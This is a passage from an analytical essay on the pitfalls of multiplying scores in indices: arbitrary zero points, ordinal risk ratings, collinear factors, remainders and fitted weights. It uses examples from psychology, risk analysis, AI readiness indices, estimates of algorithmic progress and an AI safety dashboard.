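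The same difficulty affects the theory of planned behaviour, which health researchers often use. They multiply the strength of a belief by a rating of the outcome. Suppose one person thinks a good result very likely, and another thinks a bad result very unlikely. With answers from −3 to 3, both get a product of 9. With answers from 1 to 7, the first gets 49 and the second gets 1. Hardeman, Prevost and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing multiplicative measures of beliefs in the theory of planned behaviour*, also warn that the choice of scale can affect correlations. By contrast, in *Pregnant and breastfeeding women’s intention to follow medical advice before antibiotic use*, researchers in Madagascar converted answers from a −3 to 3 scale to a 1 to 7 scale without affecting any correlation, because they averaged the answers instead of multiplying them.

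Some researchers have stopped multiplying scores. *Comparing solutions to the expectancy value muddle* recommends using beliefs about an action's consequences, and about one's control over it, without multiplying them by anything. *Factors underlying Dutch farmers' intentions to adapt their agronomic management*, a study of wheat growers, checks how much the scale matters by comparing products from several answer scales with the belief scores alone. People who build country rankings could do a similar check by recalculating the rankings with several plausible zero points.

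### Can anyone know that a zero is true?

In 2002 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues proposed a theory that required true zeros. It holds that people's attitudes, stereotypes, self-esteem and self-concept are linked by a pure product, meaning that the product alone predicts the result, without its components as separate predictors. For example, how strongly a woman associates herself with maths should depend on how strongly she identifies as female multiplied by how strongly she associates women with maths. The researchers measured these associations with the Implicit Association Test, which compares people's speed at two versions of a sorting task. They took a difference of zero to mean that neither set of associations was stronger.

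In a 2006 critique, Hart Blanton and James Jaccard objected that psychologists should be reluctant to assume true zeros at all. In *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, they accept that scales with arbitrary numbers can be good enough to test theories. They are concerned about using such scales to conclude where someone really stands on the trait being measured, as when websites use the Implicit Association Test to tell visitors about their "hidden biases".

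Greenwald, Rudman and colleagues (2005), in *Why So Little Faith?*, drafted a reply before the critique appeared. They define a "rational zero" as a value that indicates the absence of the quantity, and agree that it is unclear what zero intelligence would mean. But they argue that some differences do have such a zero. If people report a signal equally often whether or not it is there, they have no sensitivity to it. Both sides agreed that a difference between height ratings for men and for women is a bad candidate. (It could be zero simply because people judge women against other women.)

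In their reply, Greenwald and colleagues also defend a way to test the zeros along with the theory. The product of a rectangle's length and width predicts its area on its own only if both are measured from a true zero. If a faulty ruler adds 2 centimetres to every width, the product is too large by twice the length, and a regression needs length as a separate term to correct it. They therefore require the product to predict the outcome well and the separate components to add nothing to the prediction.

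They tested the method on simulated data. When the data came from a true product and the zero points were correct, it confirmed the product 89 per cent of the time. When both zero points were off by half a standard deviation, a modest error, this fell to 29 per cent. The method can also confirm a product when the effects actually add. With the values Blanton and Jaccard had used in their own simulation, it did so for 37 per cent of data sets. With values from one of Greenwald's actual experiments, the figure was 0.2 per cent.

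Greenwald and colleagues make a good case that passing the test supports both the multiplicative model and the scales' zero points. A failure is less informative, since either could be wrong. Country indices are also a difficult case for the method, because false confirmations reached 45 per cent when both components averaged two standard deviations above zero. A governance index with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 averages 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

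### Products of ordinal ratings

Risk scores usually multiply ordinal ratings, which lack equal steps and a true zero. Suppose likelihood ratings from 1 to 5 stand for annual chances of 0.1, 1, 10, 30 and 90 per cent, and severity ratings from 1 to 5 stand for losses of £1,000, £10,000, £100,000, £1 million and £10 million. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4 and one with likelihood 4 and severity 2 both score 8, but their expected annual losses are £10,000 and £3,000. Scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. A risk with likelihood 4 and severity 3 scores 12 and has an expected annual loss of £30,000, while one with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10 and has an expected annual loss of £100,000.

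If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the ratings would be logarithms, so they should be added. Ratings of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 would all mean the same expected loss. Multiplying gives 5, 8 and 9, so it understates risks that are very unlikely and very severe.

Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, show how much depends on the formula. They let a panel of experts choose between the mean of likelihood and severity, their product, and likelihood times severity squared. Their definitions treat likelihood as a probability, which has a true zero. For the calculations, however, they switch to ratings from 1 ("ultra residual") to 6 ("extremely severe"), because people find whole numbers easier. Here are the results for three invented risks:

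| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Mean | Product | Likelihood × severity² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 36 |
| Middling risk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Common nuisance | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The disaster ranks last under the plain product and first when severity is squared. The rating labels give no reason to prefer either formula.

Engineers use such a score in failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a part could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The product of the three ratings, called the risk priority number, runs from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, so very different failures often have the same number.

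In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". Engineers look up the three ratings in a table that assigns high, medium or low priority and gives the most weight to severity. The table still rests on judgement, but its designers could judge each combination of ratings directly, so the ratings no longer need equal steps or a true zero.

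### Rescaling to the range 0 to 1

Analysts often put factors on a common scale before multiplying, with the formula

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Min-max rescaling sets the zero at the lowest score in the data. The country with that score gets a product of zero however capable it is, and every other country's product depends on that lowest score. Suppose governance scores run from 30 to 90. Country P has a capability of 0.9 and a governance score of 40, which rescales to 0.17. Country Q has a capability of 0.5 and a governance score of 60, which rescales to 0.5. Q's product is higher, at 0.25 to P's 0.15. If the analyst then adds a country with a governance score of 10, the rescaled scores of P and Q rise to 0.375 and 0.625, and P's product becomes the higher one, at 0.34 to Q's 0.31.

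Using the same limits for every edition of an index, such as 0 and 100, would prevent this reversal, but the choice of lower limit still determines the zero point. If the original measure has a true zero, the analyst can divide each score by the highest score without subtracting anything, which preserves all ratios.

### Scores that are already logarithms

Some published scores are logarithms, as decibels are. A 60-decibel sound has a thousand times the power of a 30-decibel sound, not twice the power. Suppose an index gives computing capacity as a base-10 logarithm. Country R scores 4 and has a governance score of 0.5, while country S scores 3 and has a governance score of 0.8. Multiplying the scores directly gives 2.0 for R and 2.4 for S, so S leads, even though R has ten times the computing capacity. Exponentiating first, which turns 4 into 10,000 and 3 into 1,000, gives 5,000 for R and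 800 for S, so R leads.

The zero of a logarithmic score also depends on the unit. If capacity is measured in units 100 times larger, both scores fall by 2, the products become 1.0 and 0.8, and R leads even without exponentiating. After exponentiating, changing the unit only multiplies every country's result by the same number.

Exponentiating scores with doubtful zeros before multiplying them makes adding a constant to a score harmless. For countries X and Y, the products would be e^10 and e^9, where e is about 2.72, and adding 5 to governance would multiply both by the same amount. But this gives the same ranking as adding the original scores. It also assumes that each extra point multiplies real governance quality by 2.72, which needs separate evidence.

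Busemeyer and Jones use the same step to show that a product can fit data even when the underlying causes add. If performance is the sum of ability and motivation, and each test score is the exponential of the quantity it measures, the performance score will equal the product of the ability and motivation scores. Rogers (1998), in *Psychological Measurement and Statistical Inference*, likewise concludes that researchers using weak scales can't say firmly whether an interaction exists or how strong it is. But if more capability helps in well-governed countries and does harm in badly governed ones, no order-preserving change to the outcome scale can turn that pattern into a sum.

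## Whether the factors can be separated in data

Even with good measurement scales, it may be impossible to tell how much each factor contributes. If AI benefits one country more than another, the first country may have better technology, better governance or both. The exponents a and b are meant to show how much each factor matters. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Some exponents in multiplicative models are not identifiable, and estimating others precisely would require data from more countries than exist.

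Separating the factors is mainly a problem for causal models. Whoever writes a scoring rule chooses its exponents, so they don't have to be estimated. In a probability chain every exponent is 1, but forecasters need a separate record for each step to estimate its probability. If they know only that 4 per cent of projects end in an accident, the three steps might have probabilities of 50, 40 and 20 per cent, or of 10, 80 and 50 per cent.

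### When we observe only the product

Suppose we know the product of capability and governance for each country but have measured neither of them. For any positive number c,

(c × A) × (G ÷ c) = A × G

A country with a product of 12 might have a capability of 3 and a governance score of 4, or 6 and 2. This split can differ from country to country, so we can't even tell from the products which country is more capable.

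Measuring both factors helps, and their units don't matter, because the constant k absorbs them. An unknown power does more damage. Suppose we have a test score M that equals A^p, but we don't know p. Then A = M^(1/p), and

A^a = M^(a/p)

A regression on the test score estimates a ÷ p. An estimate of 0.5 could mean that a is 0.5 and p is 1, or that a is 1 and p is 2. Adding countries makes the estimate of the ratio more precise but doesn't help determine a or p separately. The estimate can still help predict outcomes from scores on that test. But an analyst who finds an exponent of 0.5 on a capability index and 1 on a governance index can't conclude that governance matters more than capability.

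The same problem arises when researchers measure the capability of AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the equation

score = S(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Doubling every α and halving every C and D gives exactly the same predicted scores, and so does adding the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a convention. They set the slope of one benchmark, a language test called WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

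They then related capability to the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Their formula is task length = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). The 3.69 depends on the scale chosen for C. If they had set WinoGrande's slope to 2, every C would be half as large and the coefficient would be 7.38, with the same predictions. The choice of scale doesn't affect comparisons of differences in C. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 under either convention.

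### Factors that rise and fall together

When we have measured both factors, the next difficulty is that they may hardly ever move separately. For a regression of log Y on log A and log G,

variance of the estimate of a = s² ÷ (n × v × (1 − ρ²))

Here s² is the variance that the model leaves unexplained, n is the number of countries, v is the variance of log A, and ρ is the correlation between log A and log G. With a correlation of 0.9, the last term is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the variance of the estimate is 1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.3 times what it would be if the factors were uncorrelated, and the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide. A study of 144 countries would need about 760 to regain the lost precision, nearly four times as many as exist. The variance multiplier rises steeply as the correlation nears 1, from 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 to 50 at 0.99.

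Such data are still informative about what happens when both factors rise together. If the two logged factors vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate of a + b is about half what it would be with uncorrelated factors, while the variance of the estimate of a − b is ten times as large. A model can therefore predict results well while its estimates of the separate exponents are almost worthless, and it will mislead a government that wants to improve only one factor.

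Correlations this high could well occur in AI data. *Measuring governance or wealth?* (Brik, 2026) examines whether AI readiness indices measure what they are supposed to. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026), which introduces the Effective Cognitive Population, cites Brik's study as showing that these indices follow national wealth and governance so closely that we can't assume they add anything new. Shin finds a similar income gradient in the 144-country data. Such overlap is a problem for models that multiply readiness by governance. If readiness were proportional to governance quality, the product would be proportional to governance quality squared.

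Shin's regressions show how the estimated effect of one factor can change when a correlated factor is added. In a regression that includes physical and human capital, a rise of 0.1 in AI opportunity (digital infrastructure and innovation, on a scale from 0 to 1) is associated with about 10 per cent more output per person. Adding governance reduces this to about 4 per cent. The coefficient on opportunity falls from 0.98 to 0.37, and the new estimate has a standard error of 0.43. Its 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to 1.2, which includes both no effect and the original estimate.

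Analysts also have to decide which index to use, and the indices disagree. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five indices of countries' readiness for AI or digital technology and found an average correlation of 0.47. With two newer indices, the average fell to 0.33. The correlation is 0.93 between the indices of the IMF and the consultancy Oxford Insights, but only 0.05 between those of Tortoise Media and the OECD. Estonia comes 5th on the IMF's list and 32nd on Tortoise's. Some of this disagreement is intentional, because one index covers public services and another covers start-ups. But even their scores for innovation and research, which ought to measure much the same thing, have an average correlation of only 0.58. Levy Yeyati notes that differences in the countries and years covered also lower these figures.

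Levy Yeyati concludes that the indices are mostly weakly related to income, which seems to contradict Brik. This conclusion is based on correlations between GDP and the innovation and research scores, which range from 0.01 for Stanford's index to 0.70 for the IMF's. The difference may partly reflect coverage, since Stanford covers 36 countries and the IMF 174, and a correlation is usually lower in a sample with a narrower range of incomes. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because an index with at most 40 countries also reaches 0.70. It would be safer to calculate the correlation for the index and countries in question than to rely on either general conclusion.

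Disagreement between indices is a sign of measurement error, which biases the estimated exponents more when the factors are correlated. Suppose the two logged factors have equal variance, a correlation of 0.9, and true exponents of 1. An analyst measures capability perfectly, but the governance index contains random error with a quarter of the variance of true governance. A regression would then estimate exponents of about 1.5 for capability and 0.4 for governance, because capability stands in for the part of governance that the index misses. Adding more countries would not correct this bias. Two governance indices with this much error would have a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than for most of the pairs that Levy Yeyati compared.

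### A factor computed as a remainder

An equation always fits when one factor is simply the result divided by the others, like governance quality defined as benefit per unit of capability. Economists have argued over a subtler version since 1974, when Anwar Shaikh published *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra*. His target was the aggregate production function, in which a country's output is

V = T × L^s × K^(1−s)

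where L is labour, K is capital and T is technology. Economists can't observe T, so they usually calculate it by dividing output by the other two terms. The result is total factor productivity.

Shaikh's argument starts from national accounts, in which all output is paid out as wages or profits:

V = w × L + r × K

Here w is the average wage and r is the rate of profit on capital. If s is labour's share of income, it follows for small changes that

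growth of V = s × (growth of w + growth of L) + (1 − s) × (growth of r + growth of K)

If the share s stays constant, adding up these growth rates over time gives

V = constant × w^s × r^(1−s) × L^s × K^(1−s)

This has the same form as the production function, with wages and profit rates in place of technology. Suppose wages rise by 2 per cent, the profit rate stays the same, labour grows by 1 per cent and capital by 3 per cent. With a labour share of 0.6, output grows by 3 per cent. Labour and capital account for 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 percentage points of this, and an economist would call the remaining 1.2 points technical progress. But the 1.2 is just 0.6 times the growth in wages, which follows from bookkeeping regardless of how production changed.

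Shaikh illustrated this with an invented economy whose data points spelled HUMBUG on a graph. The production function fitted it almost perfectly. Robert Solow, whose method Shaikh was criticising, replied that the function fits these data badly if technology has to improve at a steady rate. Shaikh answered that a more flexible trend restores the fit. Both were right about the arithmetic, because the equation can fail only if the analyst restricts the remainder in advance rather than letting it take any value each year.

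Jesus Felipe and John McCombie have since extended the critique to much of the research that uses production functions. They argue that measuring output and capital in money causes the problem, and that using physical quantities would avoid it. Defenders of production functions reply that in competitive markets labour's exponent should equal its share of income, so a match between the two supports the theory. But the accounts would produce the same match without competitive markets, so the match is weak evidence for either side.

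A remainder can still be informative if it agrees with something measured independently. Shin took the part of output per person that the Effective Cognitive Population and physical capital don't explain, and compared it with ratings of government effectiveness, corruption control and regulatory quality. The correlations were all about 0.1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so Shin doesn't treat this remainder as a measure of institutional quality.

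Analysts can also create a correlation by explaining an index with one of its own parts. A World Bank blog post names regulation and ethics as the main driver when countries score better on the IMF's preparedness index than the complexity of their economies would suggest. But regulation and ethics is one of the four parts that add up to the index. Even if the four parts were unrelated and varied equally, each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the total. Since this is true of all four, regulation's ranking first may still be informative, though perhaps it shows only that regulation depends less on the type of economy than the other parts do.

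### Factors that respond to one another

US officials have often set priorities for protecting buildings and infrastructure from terrorism with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objects that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox argues that attackers look for weak points before choosing their targets, so threat depends on vulnerability.

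Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody will attack one of two sites, and a successful attack on either would cost £10 million. An attack would succeed 60 per cent of the time at the first site and 50 per cent at the second. The attacker chooses the first, so the expected loss is £1.2 million a year. If guards reduce the first site's vulnerability to 10 per cent, the formula gives a new expected loss of £0.2 million there, an apparent saving of £1 million. But the attacker now goes to the second site, where the expected loss is £1 million, so the guards save only £0.2 million.

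The formula is correct as a probability chain both before and after the guards arrive. The mistake is to change one term and leave the others unchanged. Cox recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best outcome.

Governance can respond to AI capability in a similar way, and some people think it should. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, base their index on the principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development. If every government followed this principle exactly, so that G = A^r, the model would become

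A^a × G^b = A^(a + r × b)

No amount of data could then separate a from b. Suppose Y is the harm from AI, capability has an exponent of 1, governance has an exponent of −1, and r is 1. The exponents cancel, so harm stays constant even as capability grows tenfold. An analyst who looked only at capability and harm would conclude that capability is harmless, when better governance has offset every increase.

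Harm can also affect governance directly. Zeng and colleagues report a twelvefold increase in recorded AI risk incidents in 2023. If legislators pass rules after incidents, countries with the most harm will also have the most rules, and in a simple comparison, rules would appear to cause harm.

AI readiness and governance may each affect the other. *AI readiness and public governance in Africa* examines how digital preparedness affects the quality of governance in 53 countries, while *Policy, Governance, and Technology* uses governance to explain AI readiness in 155 countries. If both effects are real, neither can be estimated from the overall correlation between readiness and governance.

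### Computing power times algorithmic efficiency

All of these difficulties appear in a product that AI researchers use to explain technical progress:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If developers use four times as much compute and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute is twelve times as large. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, collects estimates of the efficiency gain that range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

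Ho and colleagues estimate the gain by treating capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of compute:

C = k × log F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. This was a sensible way to hold methods constant, because compute and methods have improved together over the years. Once k is known, the equation gives

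log of efficiency gain = (rise in C ÷ k) − rise in log F

Efficiency is thus estimated as a remainder, and the estimate is very sensitive to k. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year (a natural logarithm of 1.5), the efficiency gain is about 3.5-fold a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20, but about 22-fold with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho and colleagues' estimates for these two families are 4-fold and 20-fold. Their central estimate is 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

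The familiar figure of about 3 times a year comes from an earlier paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They took an equation that predicts a model's error rate from its size and amount of training data, and multiplied both quantities by exponential functions of the calendar year. This assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that true growth is perhaps as much as nine times slower. For example, if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation attributes part of their advantage to compute and understates the gain in efficiency.

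The highest of the recent estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper takes a fixed score on a capability index, finds the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Across scores, the median fall is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average in logarithms gives about 60-fold.

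The individual results vary enormously. For a score of 45, the fall was nearly 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out this score reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable and blamed two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author recalculated without them and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim about the two models. The author expects 20-fold overall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

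MIRI's estimate differs from others partly because MIRI asks how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability. Catching up can take much less compute than getting there first, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capability of the earlier model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain if we ignore the compute that went into BERT, but no gain if we include it.

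The product itself may also be too simple. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that the benefit of better methods depends on how much compute developers use. According to Epoch AI's account, they compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Between these two points, efficiency grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. Effective compute is then

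F × F^0.42 = F^1.42

Ehrlich and Holdren objected that the factors in I = PAT were not independent, since impact per person depended on population. Algorithmic progress and compute are linked in the same way. The transformer's advantage over older architectures grows with compute, so a developer who adopts it once and then only buys more computers will appear to make algorithmic progress every year. We can correctly attribute that gain to either the transformer or the added computers.

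The total gain since the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23 times a year, when extrapolated to 10^23 operations, about the largest scale in the study. Most of it comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the result depends on a trend continuing over another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and further training after the initial phase, which may explain why the estimate is low.

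| Estimate | What it compares | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models of 2012–2023, with efficiency depending only on the year | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, with the effect of compute taken from three Llama families | About 6 times (1–50) |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to reach a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or about 60 times (weighted average) |
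| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Old and new methods in new experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 operations | 2.23 times |

The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on which capability level researchers choose as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. For a hard target, early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

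Agreement between estimates can therefore be partly accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models (LLMs), cites three separate sources that all put algorithmic progress at 3 to 4x a year. One of them divided the fall in the price of open models by the fall in hardware prices. The result is another remainder, so it includes anything else that affects prices. There is good evidence that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling several-fold a year, but it doesn't support a precise division of progress between computing power and algorithms.

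### Data that would help

The most direct way to separate the factors is to vary one while holding the other fixed. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with a much later OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute but does far better on a general knowledge test. This gives an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Epoch doesn't have to estimate the effect of extra compute, though it still has to convert test scores to compute. A stronger design would use much more compute than Gundlach and colleagues did, but like them would train models with old and new methods at several scales each. The two factors are separable if new methods give the same percentage gain at every scale.

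Nobody can assign governance to countries in this way, but analysts can measure it more than once. They can correct for the error in one governance index by using a second index to predict it, then putting the predicted values into the regression. In the example above, this would recover the true exponents of 1 and 1. The method works only if the two indices have unrelated errors, which is doubtful if both rely on the same surveys or government reports.

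Studying changes within countries over time can remove the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a country's legal tradition. *Policy, Governance, and Technology* does this for 2020 to 2024. However, its predictors of AI readiness include human capital, data availability, infrastructure and innovation capacity, which are also dimensions of Oxford Insights' readiness index. If the study took its outcome from that index, part of the relationship is true by construction, and following countries over time doesn't remove that part.

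Short periods are another obstacle, because governance changes slowly. Suppose true governance has a variance of 1 between countries but only 0.05 within a country over five years, while the index has a random error with a variance of 0.25. Error then accounts for a fifth of the index's variance between countries and five-sixths of its variance within a country. Index publishers also revise their methods, so a country's score can change even if its governance hasn't. Changes in the IMF's preparedness index can't be studied yet, since Shin found only one published year, 2023.

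A natural experiment is an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the other factor or the outcome. For example, a shipping accident that delays deliveries of AI chips to some countries would reduce their computing power without directly changing their laws. Export controls are less suitable because governments aim them at countries whose capability worries them, and those countries may respond with new laws and subsidies. To study governance, researchers could compare firms just above and just below the size at which a rule starts to apply. This would show the rule's effect on firms of about that size. To test whether that effect multiplies with capability, they would need similar size cutoffs in industries with very different levels of capability.

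## How exponents and functional forms are chosen

A multiplicative model needs an exponent for each factor, even when the data can't determine it. Many modellers give every factor the same exponent, and some ask experts or let users decide. Others estimate the exponents by regression, or fit them to the same outcome the index is meant to explain. Modellers also have to decide whether to multiply the factors at all, since there are many other ways to combine them.

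### Equal exponents and the STIRPAT regression

Equal exponents are the simplest choice. In a scoring rule, only the ratio between exponents affects the ranking, so A × G and √(A × G) rank countries identically. In a causal model, the exponents' size also matters, because doubling both factors quadruples the result if each exponent is 1 but only doubles it if each is 0.5.

In 1994 the sociologists Thomas Dietz and Eugene Rosa turned I = PAT into a regression so that data could decide the exponents. Rosa, York and Dietz (2004), in *Reflections on the STIRPAT Research Program*, explain that the name STIRPAT stands for stochastic estimation of impacts by regression on population, affluence and technology. The equation is

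I = k × P^b × A^c × T^d × e

where e is whatever the other terms don't explain. As *A Spatial Panel Data Analysis of Economic Growth, Urbanization, and NOx Emissions* points out, I = PAT amounts to setting every coefficient to 1 in advance. The regression can instead find that 1 per cent more people go with 0.8 or 1.3 per cent more pollution.

Calculating technology as I ÷ (P × A) would only reproduce the identity, so researchers either measure it separately or, as many do, leave it in e. If they leave it in e, the exponent on affluence includes any change in technology that accompanies higher income. An exponent of 0.8 means that a country with 10 per cent more income per person has about 2 per cent lower emissions per unit of output.

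In 2003 Richard York, Rosa and Dietz applied a refined version to countries' carbon dioxide emissions and to their energy footprints, a broader measure that also covers firewood, hydropower and nuclear power. They used logarithms of the variables and, as *The POETICs of industrial carbon dioxide emissions in Japan* describes, read the coefficients as elasticities. The exponent on population was close to 1 for both measures. Affluence increased both too, but no single exponent described its effect. As countries got richer, a further 1 per cent of income went from adding more than 1 per cent to carbon dioxide emissions to adding less, while for the energy footprint the pattern was the reverse. To allow for this, they added a squared term:

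log I = constant + b × log P + c × log A + c₂ × (log A)²

The elasticity for affluence is now c + 2 × c₂ × log A, which changes with income, so the equation is no longer a plain product of powers.

Rosa and colleagues wrote in 2004 that all their analyses showed impacts rising in proportion to population. That is hard to reconcile with *Effects of population and affluence on CO2 emissions* (Dietz and Rosa, 1997), which found diseconomies of scale in the largest nations rather than direct proportionality. The 1997 paper also found that the effect of affluence peaked at about $10,000 per person and then declined, while the 2004 summary reports that impacts keep rising with income, with few exceptions. Estimated exponents thus depend on the countries, the pollutant and the shape of the curve, even within one research team.

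Exponents also depend on whether researchers compare countries with one another or follow them over time. The 2017 study *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?* followed countries from 1950 to 2010 and tested whether population and income per person have equal exponents. The exponent on population was nearly seven times the exponent on income. By that estimate, a 1 per cent smaller population would offset the emissions from almost 7 per cent more income per person, compared with only 1 per cent more under I = PAT.

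### Exponents from experts and users

When no outcome data exist, the modeller can ask experts. Asking how important governance is on a scale from 1 to 10 produces numbers with no clear relation to an exponent. A more useful question is how many times better governance would have to be to make up for losing half of a country's capability. If the answer is m,

a ÷ b = log m ÷ log 2

An expert who answers "twice as good" chooses equal exponents, and one who answers "four times" gives capability twice the exponent of governance. Experts will disagree, so the modeller should report the ranking for a range of exponents, such as the 27 combinations for the Effective Cognitive Population.

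Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, leave the choice to the user. They tested 18 AI models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which cover weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a safety score s from 0 to 100, and a published index supplies its capability c. The dashboard combines them as

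score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

and the user sets w with a slider. At w = 0 only the safety tests count. At w = 1 only capability counts, and the least capable model gets the best score.

Suppose model P has a safety score of 70 and a capability of 50, while model Q has 30 and 10. At w = 0.5, P leads with a score of 59 to Q's 52. The scores are equal at w = 0.59, and Q leads above that because its low capability limits the damage its poor behaviour can do. The choice of w depends on whether someone worries more about what a model is inclined to do, which favours a low w, or about what it could do if misused, which favours a high one. Experiments on the models cannot settle which w is right, because it is part of a scoring rule.

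The slider makes the judgement visible, but users may not understand what they are adjusting. In a survey of 21 volunteers, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only 14 agreed that they understood how the capability weights are determined, and only 10 that they understood what the score does *not* represent. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures may be lower.

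The number 100 in the formula is also a choice. Raising a model's capability c from 10 to 20 reduces (100 − c) by 11 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 halves (100 − c). If the publisher of the capability index made its tests harder, every model's c would fall and every safety rating with w above zero would improve, though the models would be just as dangerous as before.

### Weights fitted to the outcome

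Estimating exponents to learn how factors affect an outcome is ordinary regression. If the estimates are then turned into an index, their fit to the same data does not prove that the index works. A regression picks the weights that best match the outcome in that data, so some agreement is guaranteed. Even five indicators made of random numbers would, on average, explain about 26 per cent of the variance in an outcome across 20 countries.

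Albous and Anouze (2025), in *From Vision to Validation*, built an index of AI adoption for governments in the six Gulf states. They surveyed 203 mid- and senior-level officials about technical infrastructure, organisational readiness, the governance environment and the benefits of AI in their agencies. A statistical model of how the first three affect the perceived benefits gave coefficients of 0.657, 0.016 and 0.206. Dividing each by their total gives the weights:

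index = (0.75 × infrastructure + 0.02 × readiness + 0.23 × governance) × 20

This is a weighted sum, not a product, but an analyst who used logarithms could fit exponents in the same way. (The multiplier of 20 is meant to give a scale from 0 to 100. Since answers run from 1 to 5, the lowest possible score is 20, which is harmless in a sum but would matter in a product.)

The model explains 70 per cent of the variance in perceived benefits. With only three predictors and 203 people, very little of that can be due to chance. The more serious problem is that the same officials rated both the causes and the results, so an official who is enthusiastic about AI may give high marks to everything. Albous and Anouze considered this and report that no single factor accounted for most of the variance in the answers. But in their own analysis of the same eleven questions, one component accounts for 77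 per cent of it.

A clustering method put all 69 surveyed officials from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in a high-adoption group and all 134 from the other four states in a moderate one. The high group gave average answers of 4 or 5 to every question, and the moderate group averaged 3. Much of the apparent effect of infrastructure could therefore reflect a general difference between the two sets of countries.

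The weight of 2 per cent on readiness is especially doubtful. Readiness correlates at 0.75 with perceived benefits, but also at 0.84 with infrastructure, so it is hard to separate the effects of readiness and infrastructure. The 95 per cent interval for the readiness coefficient runs from −0.25 to 0.28. At the upper end, with the other coefficients unchanged, readiness would have a weight of about 24 per cent. A ministry that wanted to raise its score would spend almost nothing on skills and leadership, although the survey doesn't rule out that these matter a good deal. Albous and Anouze allow users to choose other weights on theoretical grounds. A fairer test of the fitted weights would be to apply them to agencies outside the survey and compare the scores with an outcome such as waiting times for public services.

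### The trade-offs that exponents imply

Whatever their source, exponents determine how much of one factor makes up for a loss of another. For a small change that leaves Y = k × A^a × G^b the same,

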